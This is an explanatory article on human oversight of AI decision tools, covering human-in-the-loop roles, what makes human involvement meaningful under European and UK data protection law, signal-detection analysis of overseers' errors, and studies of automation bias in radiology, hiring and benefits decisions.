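# Human oversight of AI: what the human-in-the-loop role requires for fairness, transparency, safety, security, privacy, inclusiveness and dignity

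## What a human in the loop is and what the role is for

Human oversight of AI means giving named people the job of watching an AI system and stepping in when its outputs could cause harm. Governments and companies use it when software helps make decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview or a welfare payment. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites Ben Green's count of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions, meaning significant decisions about a person that an organisation makes without anyone really considering the case and being able to change the result. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including software for hiring and credit scoring.

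### Who oversees a tool that reads head scans

Hospitals use AI to look for bleeding inside the skull on computed tomography (CT) scans. Such bleeding needs fast treatment, but reports come late when a department is full or short of staff at night. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* gives this as a reason for the interest in these tools. The tool marks suspicious scans, and a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading images, makes the diagnosis. The company that develops the tool is its provider, the hospital is its deployer, and the patient is the affected person.

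How much work the radiologist still has depends on how often the tool errs. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) compared one commercial tool, RAPID ICH, with specialists' readings of 844 scans from a Danish emergency department. The specialists found bleeding in 63 scans. The tool flagged 55 of those and missed eight, nearly all with small bleeds. It also flagged 203 scans that showed no bleeding, so about four in five of its flags were false. The cause was often thickened membranes or calcium deposits, which look like blood on CT.

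Those scans date from 2021, and the provider has since released a version with much better reported accuracy. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports that, in key studies under clinical conditions, such tools detect 92 to 98.1 per cent of bleeds and correctly leave 89.7 to 96 per cent of clear scans unflagged. But because most patients have no bleed, even an accurate tool leaves many results to check. If a tool that was right 95 per cent of the time on both measures read 1,000 scans, 75 of which showed bleeding (the Danish share), it would miss about four bleeds and raise about 46 false alarms.

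The radiologist who reads the scan is best placed to catch those errors. They can accept the flag, ignore it, or override it by rejecting or changing the tool's output. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this real-time oversight, in which someone monitors single outputs and corrects or stops them before they do harm. Software can help direct the radiologist's attention. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five further models on the same task and counted how many agreed with a commercial detector on each of 2,919 scans. Where few agree, the radiologist should set the detector's answer aside and read the scan as usual. The method cannot catch errors that all the models share with the detector. On 138 scans, all five models agreed with the detector and were wrong, mostly because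 the bleed was extremely subtle or something else closely resembled one.

A radiologist who sees one scan at a time is unlikely to notice that the tool is getting worse. Its accuracy can drift over months as the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. In systemic oversight, senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers look for such changes by studying results across many cases, and they can retrain the tool, limit its use or suspend it. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes such monitoring for 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, none of them a bleeding detector. Two of the algorithms stopped receiving scans, one because the label on a type of scan had changed and the routing software no longer recognised it. The team noticed when the weekly count of runs fell to zero.

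Compliance oversight enforces the rules. Hospital compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies use audits, incident reports and negligence claims, and depending on their powers they can order retraining, restrict the tool or withdraw its certification. This depends on people reporting what they see. If a radiologist corrects a missed bleed but tells nobody, the fault remains and could affect other patients. Adding overseers does not automatically help. When Gaube and colleagues analysed a hiring system in the same way, they found two designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the job to the other. Their framework came out of a seminar of researchers, who tried it on four worked cases but did not measure whether organisations that arrange oversight this way cause less harm.

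### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes a person's position in relation to each output. A human in the loop must act before the output takes effect, like a radiologist who has to sign the report before anyone treats the patient. A human on the loop watches the system act on its own and can step in. A shift leader would be on the loop if the tool reordered the queue of waiting scans by itself and the leader could move a scan back up.

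When humans are out of the loop, nobody checks the individual output. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses letting an AI tool report the X-rays on which it finds nothing wrong, with no radiologist involved. Hospitals would then lose the audits that compare radiologists' reports for discrepancies, and the paper suggests that radiologists check the tool by reading a random selection of the "normal" X-rays. A system can therefore have systemic oversight without a person in the loop, or a person in the loop without systemic oversight.

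Whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift, which is fully automatic if the task is to move the cabin but has every passenger in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, when software flags scans for a radiologist, no human is in the loop of flagging, but the radiologist is in the loop of diagnosing patients. Their own definition of a human in the loop is deliberately narrow. It covers only people involved in a particular decision, which excludes those who design the system or choose the data it learns from. It does include people who only watch the decision being made or who cannot do the job effectively, because Crootof and colleagues want to examine laws that put a person in place without making sure that the person can succeed.

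### What oversight should protect

Laws and ethics codes set out seven values that oversight should serve. Safety is protection from accidental harm, as when the tool misses a bleed because a new scanner produces slightly different images. Security is protection from hostile or unauthorised action, as when an intruder alters the images or corrupts the data the tool learns from. The tool may miss the same bleed in both cases, but an overseer needs different evidence to find a fault than to find an attacker.

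Fairness means a system does not treat some people worse than others without good reason, such as by missing more bleeds in one group of patients. Inclusiveness concerns who can use and benefit from a system, and who has a say in how it is built, run and overseen. A tool could make errors equally often for every group of patients even if nobody had consulted any of them about it.

Transparency means that overseers and affected people can find out that an AI system is in use and understand enough about its part in a decision to question the result. Privacy is people's control over who sees and uses information about them. It can conflict with oversight, since an audit may let more staff see a patient's scans. Dignity, which Crootof and colleagues call hard to define, requires respecting each person as someone with their own life to direct, and rules out treating people as objects.

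### Nine reasons to involve a person

A hospital might want a radiologist in the loop for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for a human in the loop, and one person can fill several at once.

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, fit the result to the circumstances or counter bias | A doctor revises a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient refuses them. |
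| Resilience | To limit the damage when the system fails | A pilot takes over when the autopilot puts the aircraft into a dive. |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision | An official explains to a prisoner why the board refused parole. |
| Dignitary | To treat the affected person as a person | A judge passes sentence even though software could predict reoffending more accurately. |
| Accountability | To make someone answerable for the outcome | A doctor with the final say over a software recommendation bears responsibility for the treatment. |
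| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about automation | An agency adds an official's signature to an automated process so that it can point to a human. |
| Friction | To slow the system down | A trader must approve each trade that a high-speed program proposes. |
| "Warm body" | To preserve a human job | A haulage firm keeps a driver in a self-driving lorry so that the driver stays employed. |
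| Interface | To help people deal with the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialised software and explains the result. |

Judging how well a person performs in the loop requires knowing which of these jobs the person has. Someone who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who is there to justify a decision needs insight into how the system reached it but, according to Crootof and colleagues, does not need the power to change it. Someone who is there to take the blame for a system that others designed only needs to be present.

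Michigan's unemployment agency shows why the purpose of the role matters. Its MIDAS software accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent were wrong, though the two sets of cases may have differed, so the reviewers may not account for the whole improvement. Even if they do, reviewers who were there to correct errors failed, because nearly half of the accusations were still false, whereas reviewers who were there as stand-ins would have succeeded just by letting the agency say that a person had looked.

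Organisations also have reasons to keep the purpose vague. Professions that want to protect their jobs can argue that they are needed to catch errors, and a manufacturer is unlikely to admit that the driver of its automated lorry is there to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators who do not want to define the role themselves could require the designer or the deployer to state it. That would not settle conflicts between roles. If a court keeps a human judge to preserve dignity, but the judge predicts less accurately than the software, someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

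### Why lists of strengths mislead

Automation changes the human's task, so putting a person in the loop may not combine the strengths of humans and machines. Once software does the routine part, the person has to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens, which people do badly. The person also has to notice what the software has left out, and gets less practice in the skills that an emergency will demand. A common argument for human involvement is that a combination ought to have both the speed and consistency of machines and people's ability to cope with context and surprises. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Such lists describe each working alone and don't account for how automation changes the human's work.

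Drivers improvise better than self-driving software when they meet strange debris on the road, so dividing tasks by strengths would give them control at that moment. But US regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact, too late for anyone to improvise. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), gives the Boeing 737 MAX as another example. Boeing left certain adjustments of the aircraft's stabiliser to software and expected the pilots to handle anything unusual. But the pilots had too little information and training on the software, and they hesitated or struggled to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

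The same caution applies to the head scans. Antulov and colleagues also gave the 844 scans to a first-year radiology trainee, who found more bleeds than the tool (60 of the 63) and raised fewer false alarms (72). The study cannot show whether the trainee and the tool together would do better still, because the trainee never saw the tool's flags. With the flags on the screen, the trainee would have had to dismiss some 200 false alarms, with the fatigue that brings, while trying not to assume that unflagged scans were safe. The pair might have found all 63 bleeds, or fewer than the trainee found alone, and only a test of the two together could show which. Crootof and colleagues note that, for a time, teams of a human and a chess program did beat humans and programs playing alone.

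Two opposite tendencies make the result hard to predict. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were affected too. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

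Distinguishing either tendency from good judgment requires knowing how good the advice is. It would have been reasonable for the Danish trainee to dismiss most of the tool's flags, had the trainee seen them, because most were false. Continuing to dismiss most flags from a newer, much more accurate version could become algorithm aversion. A hospital that counts only how often its radiologists override the tool cannot tell whether the overrides are reasonable or a sign of aversion.

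## When human involvement is meaningful

Under European data protection law, a decision about a person counts as solely automated unless a human is meaningfully involved in it. Organisations therefore have a reason to put a person into the process, and regulators and courts have to decide whether that person's involvement is meaningful. Presence alone cannot be the test, since reviewers at Michigan's unemployment agency took part in accusations that proved false nearly half the time. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive from that aim what an overseer needs beyond being present.

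### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from its output. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. Fitting intentions means wanting what the role exists to achieve.

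We can see what each condition adds by considering a reviewer who lacks only that one. An employer's software might give a strong job applicant a low score because she spent three years caring for a parent. A reviewer without causal power sees the mistake and wants to correct it, but the software sent the rejection the night before. A reviewer whose objections go into a file that nobody opens also lacks causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". The reviewer's power can still be limited. For a tool that advises a university admissions committee, they think it might be enough if the overseer can disregard the recommendation and report problems to the provider.

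A reviewer without epistemic access could reverse the rejection, but sees only the low score and has no reason to doubt it. Overseers may need knowledge unrelated to the software, such as why people take career breaks, but they don't need to understand everything about the software itself.

Self-control is harder to isolate. A reviewer may have the full application, a working override and a wish to be fair, and still be unable to concentrate after two hundred similar files. But a reviewer whose mind wanders also stops taking in the contents of the file, and so loses epistemic access too. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge and power often depend on self-control. It is still worth listing separately because the remedy is different. An exhausted reviewer needs a break more than extra explanations on the screen.

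Finally, a reviewer can be unwilling to correct a score even when they know it is wrong and are alert and able to change it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system when it ranks people of colour highly. Ordinary working conditions can also produce the wrong intentions. A manager who has to prevent unfairness but also invite only the best-looking candidates has conflicting duties, and an employer that demands a written report for every override gives reviewers a reason to let doubtful cases pass.

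Whether the four conditions are jointly sufficient depends on how much knowledge and power they require. Sterz and colleagues say that overseers know enough when they know what they need to achieve their objectives. On a strict reading, a reviewer who met all four conditions could never fail, because any failure would mean that some knowledge or power had been missing. The conditions would then be sufficient by definition, and an employer could not tell in advance whether its reviewers met them. On a looser reading, "enough" means what a well-prepared person can reasonably have, and the conditions are not sufficient. Predicting who will do well in a job is hard, and even an informed, alert and fair-minded reviewer can get it wrong.

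Adding competence as a fifth condition would not solve this. Sterz and colleagues leave it out because competence is mostly knowing what to do and being able to do it, which their conditions already cover. They also say that oversight can be more or less effective and that how effective it must be depends on the context, but they do not settle how much is enough. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why oversight fails than for guaranteeing that it works.

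### A careful reviewer may improve nothing

Human involvement is meaningful if the person really considers the case and can still change the result, whereas oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. One is possible without the other, although Sterz and colleagues treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms.

Suppose the hiring software rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. A conscientious reviewer reads every application and reverses 40 rejections, 20 correctly and 20 by mistake. That leaves 30 applicants wrongly rejected and 20 unsuitable ones let through, so there are still 50 errors. Every applicant had meaningful human involvement, but the employer's decisions are no more accurate than before. The applicants may still have gained something else, such as a person who can give them reasons.

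Systemic oversight can improve decisions even when each one remains solely automated. An auditor who reads a sample of last month's rejections might discover that the software penalises career breaks and have the provider correct it, which could help thousands of later applicants.

### The UK regulator's five criteria

The UK's data protection regulator applies its test to individual decisions. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on automated decision-making, which it shortens to ADM, following a change in the statute. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement is meaningful when a person:

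- reviews the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- is able to influence the outcome;
- has the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- has suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- takes into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The guidance is not yet final. The ICO closed its consultation in May and planned to publish the final version in winter 2026. The Information Commission, which has since replaced the ICO, still lists guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in its 13 November report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

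Under the draft, the person should apply the criteria to every decision they make about someone, and the organisation should record how they were involved. Occasional spot checks don't count, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. A review held only if the affected person complains doesn't count either. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software instantly decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and whose staff look at the case only if the customer challenges the result.

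Designing the system is also not enough. Designers finish their work long before the software assesses a particular person, so they cannot change that person's result. An employee who only types in the data cannot change it either. But a person can make a decision in advance by setting a simple rule. If a business chooses which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the ICO regards the choice as the business's own.

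This line is hard to draw in hiring. A filter that removes applicants without a required driving licence looks like the payment card rule, but a "fit" score does not, because the software has to judge how adaptable or resourceful each applicant is, even if recruiters chose how much weight to give each trait.

The ICO's five criteria overlap only partly with the four conditions. Influence and authority amount to causal power, and training supports epistemic access, but the ICO has no criterion for self-control or intentions. It asks instead whether the person reviewed the decision in time and took the relevant facts into account, which a regulator can check more easily than motives. The drawback is that a prejudiced manager who reads every file closely could meet all five criteria.

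### Red, amber and green candidates

In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO applies its test to a recruitment case. An employer's software labels each candidate red, amber or green and gives the recruiting manager a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and rejects the red ones after a glance. The ICO concludes that the rejections of the red candidates are solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time.

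This manager had the authority, the training and the candidates' answers but did not use them for the red group, so the same process gave some candidates meaningful human involvement and others none. Skipping the red group's answers also meant that the manager could not correct any unfair rejections. The manager will probably notice from the answers if the software rates a weak candidate green, but nobody will notice if it rates a strong candidate red, and the employer may go on believing that its red labels are reliable.

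In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, and consults other material such as CVs before deciding. The ICO sets no minimum time per candidate. This seems right, because a few seconds may be enough to see that someone lacks an essential qualification but not to assess a page of interview answers.

The case reflects what the regulator found among real employers. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence from 37 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, meeting 16 by video and receiving written replies from 21. Most thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO judged that 16 employers were probably making solely automated ones. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations. In many cases, hiring managers seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

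Those 16 cases do not show how common the practice is among UK employers, because the ICO chose employers it already thought likely to use automated tools, and the exercise was voluntary rather than an audit. But the exercise does suggest caution about organisations' own descriptions of their oversight. In a government survey that the ICO cites in its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67 per cent reported significant checking. The employers in the recruitment exercise would probably also have said they checked outputs.

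An employer in this position does not have to add a reviewer. It can either make sure that someone properly considers every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and give candidates the safeguards the law then requires, including a way to challenge the result.

### Recruiters who feel in control

Some of those employers may have been sincere. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States who use generative AI. Nearly all felt that they alone made the hiring decisions. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" one said. But another, who used AI to filter applicants, saw no need to double-check whom it removed. A third moved candidates whom an AI agent had approved to the interview stage "almost blindly", and still felt in control because she had given the agent its instructions and was responsible for the result.

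Much of the AI's influence came before anyone compared candidates. One recruiter used software to transcribe a conversation with the hiring manager about the job and turn it into interview questions and a scoring guide. Another added AI summaries of interviews to candidates' files and said that colleagues very rarely went back to the transcripts. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the criteria and information people use to decide.

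A test that covers only the final choice can miss gaps in the information the reviewer was given. A hiring manager could study every summary closely, have full authority to choose, and never learn that the software had left out a candidate's best answer. Under the ICO's criteria, the question would be whether someone who reads only the summary has taken the relevant data into account.

Surati and colleagues did not measure whether the software changed who got a job. They approached 560 people on LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, plus three found through acquaintances and referrals, so the group may not be typical. The interviews are good evidence that recruiters can feel in control while checking very little, but they cannot show how often a check would have changed the choice.

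### Who takes the decision

The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving such a score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would be left without an explanation, because the lender would owe them one that only SCHUFA could give.

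Under the ruling, an organisation cannot avoid the rules just by having an employee sign at the end, because the test is how far the score determines the result. But the court did not say how strong that influence has to be. The German court that referred the case had observed that banks almost always refuse consumer loans to applicants with poor scores. A lender would produce that pattern whether it copied the score or studied each application and nearly always found that the score was right.

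In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the ride-hailing company Uber's dismissal of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. The drivers had also had no chance to give their side beforehand. An organisation that relies on human involvement may therefore have to prove in court what its reviewers did, which is a practical reason to keep the records the ICO asks for.

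In a later case against Uber, the Dutch data protection authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber about €825 million for suspending drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and for permanently removing some with low ratings. Uber plans to appeal. It says that suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Even if that is true, a review before permanent removal would come too late to prevent drivers from losing earnings while suspended.

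### What an override rate proves

Regulators and researchers often check how frequently reviewers change a system's output. In Poland, from 2014, software at public job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, took this as a sign that the software was deciding.

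The rate cannot establish that by itself. It depends on the share of outputs that are wrong (*e*), the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer changes (*c*), and the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes by mistake (*f*):

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a system is wrong 2 per cent of the time and its reviewer catches half of the errors without making new ones. The override rate is 1 per cent, and 1 per cent of final decisions are wrong. If the system is instead wrong 20 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches one error in twenty, the override rate is still 1 per cent, but 19 per cent of final decisions are wrong.

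A high rate is not conclusive either. Reviewers reduce the number of errors only if they correct more than they introduce (*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*), which is hard to do when the system is accurate. If the system is wrong 1 per cent of the time (*e* = 0.01), a reviewer who catches four out of five errors (*c* = 0.8) but also changes 1 per cent of the correct outputs (*f* = 0.01) makes the results slightly worse.

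To tell these situations apart, an organisation could ask a second person to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output or the reviewer's decision, though that person will make mistakes too. Working conditions also help to interpret the rate. In Poland, Panoptykon pointed to clerks' lack of time and their fear of trouble with supervisors if they changed a profile. Those reasons make it much more likely that clerks were letting errors through than that the software was right 99 times in 100. The rate could still miss some of the clerks' influence if they adjusted the answers they entered until the software produced the profile they wanted.

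The time reviewers spend on a case can be more revealing, at least when it is very short. In 2023 the US news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out claims in which the test or treatment did not match the diagnoses on Cigna's list, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, however accurate the software is. A long review would prove less, since a reviewer can keep a file open without thinking about it.

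Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software only matched codes, involved no AI and helped it pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said nobody went without care as a result, because the review took place after treatment. The timing affects how serious the harm was, although a patient could still be left with the bill. Code matching is a better defence, because it makes the process resemble the ICO's payment card example, in which people decide in advance and software applies their rule. But on that account, the people who drew up the list made the decisions. The doctors who signed the refusals added no judgement of their own, and were what Crootof and colleagues call stand-ins.

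## Safety and the detection of errors

An overseer responsible for safety has to detect the system's wrong outputs and leave the correct ones alone. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing this task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people distinguish a faint signal from background noise. Here the signal is an error in the system's output. Overriding a wrong output is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and overriding a correct output is a false alarm.

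Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from response bias, which an override rate combines. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily they call an output wrong, given what they have seen, and it sets the threshold at which they step in. If two radiologists read scans equally well, the one with the lower threshold will catch more of a tool's mistakes but also reject more of its correct answers. Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, but an overseer needs a standard of fairness to identify them.

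Sensitivity depends on the clues available to the overseer as well as on eyesight and expertise. Gaube and colleagues point out that clues to an error have to reach the overseer in time, and that the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. A warning in a log that nobody opens never reaches the overseer, and one that appears among fifty others may go unnoticed.

### When checking adds errors

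The earlier condition for useful overrides still applies: overseers must correct more errors than they introduce. With *p* for the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* for the share of those that the overseer catches and *f* for the share of correct outputs that the overseer overrides, it reads:

*h* × *p* > *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 5 per cent are wrong. The overseer catches 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrides 10 per cent of the correct outputs. Of the 50 errors, the overseer fixes 30 and misses 20. But the overseer also turns 95 of the 950 correct outputs into errors, which brings the total to 115, more than twice as many as with no overseer. To break even, the overseer would have to wrongly override no more than about 3.2 per cent of the correct outputs.

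A higher threshold would reduce both false alarms and hits. The standard version of the theory assumes that the apparent evidence of an error follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another, centred higher, for wrong ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves: *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a share into standard deviations. This overseer's sensitivity is about 1.5, and only the threshold varies in the table.

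| Threshold for overriding | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct outputs overridden, of 950 | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, as in the example | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| High (1 per cent false alarms) | 11 | 10 | 49 |
| The best possible | 6 | 3 | 47 |

Even with the best threshold, this overseer removes only three errors per thousand outputs. If their sensitivity doubled, the best threshold would leave about 20 errors. Telling overseers to be more or less suspicious therefore achieves little compared with helping them see which outputs are wrong.

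The calculation assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that overriding a wrong output produces a right one, and that the overseer performs equally well throughout. It also treats all errors as equally harmful, which is often false in safety work. In the example, the overseer catches 30 errors and adds 95, so the review is still worthwhile if each error caught would do more than about 3.2 times as much harm as each error added. A hospital might well accept 95 unnecessary second scans to find 30 missed bleeds.

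### Why watching is hard

The same model explains why overseers miss rare errors even when they behave sensibly. If the system were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the overseer in the example would minimise total errors by letting nearly everything through, and would catch roughly one error in 75. An overseer who finds that almost all their suspicions are unfounded has good reason to stop acting on them.

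Human overseers also struggle to stay attentive. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She also noted the irony that designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask people to check that the automation works. Sterz and colleagues see the same irony in AI for medical diagnosis, where doctors oversee a system meant to prevent their own mistakes.

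Bainbridge's other irony is that the operator, already short of practice, takes control when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. They also have to work out what has been happening before they can decide what to do. Better automation makes this worse, because failures become rarer and the operator has less reason to expect one. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, draw on this research to argue that designers should not rely on people to catch a highly reliable system's errors after the fact.

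An AI system can also mislead the overseer directly, because its output becomes part of the evidence. In the experiment described earlier from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on the standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

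| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five members, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The radiologists always had a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how they would have rated the same images alone. The suggestions' error rate of 30 per cent was also far higher than a hospital would tolerate. The results are strong evidence that wrong advice can sway experts, but not of how often it does so in a clinic.

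A tool can also mislead people when it fails to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a small eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

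### Doctors and a failing heart-sound tool

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when a tool they have reason to trust stops working. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96 per cent accurate in testing, but had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that the system was broken.

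The participants' accuracy fell with the tool's, from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the first block they did worse than the tool alone, which was right 90 per cent of the time. In the later blocks they corrected some of its mistakes and did better than the tool, but worse than participants did before they saw its answers. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the tool had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed.

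Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the tool's, and could then revise it. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to make people harder to mislead, but it did not help. In the last block, people who had judged first got 52 per cent of their final answers correct, against 65 per cent for those who saw the tool's answer from the start. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it does not support the idea that judging first protects patients.

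The initial answers of participants who judged first did not get significantly worse during the session, so the problem was that they abandoned correct answers. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the tool, which suggests they may have doubted themselves before they doubted it. Schlicker and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative. They also note that participants had no patient to examine and that real failures may be subtler or intermittent. A tool that fails slowly over months would probably be harder to catch than one that fails within 40 recordings.

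Schlicker and colleagues suggest two tests of successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants in their experiment failed the first test while the tool was working well, and the second once it was not. The first test matters for a clinic that would otherwise let the tool decide by itself, and the second for a clinic that would otherwise have no tool.

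Some failures are nearly impossible to detect by looking at one patient at a time. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. A doctor who dismisses one false alert learns little about the other alerts, and may never find out which patients the model missed.

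### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

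People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as many oversight rules require.

One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, overseers add least accuracy where the system is much better than they are, which is also where organisations have most reason to use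 it.

The pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers and again found that people did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53). In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this analysis, with limited human checking.

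These averages are not enough to decide whether to have an overseer, because most experiments measure ordinary performance, and an overseer may be there to prevent one rare disaster. An overseer who slightly reduces average accuracy could still be worth having, just as 95 unnecessary scans may be worth doing to find 30 bleeds.

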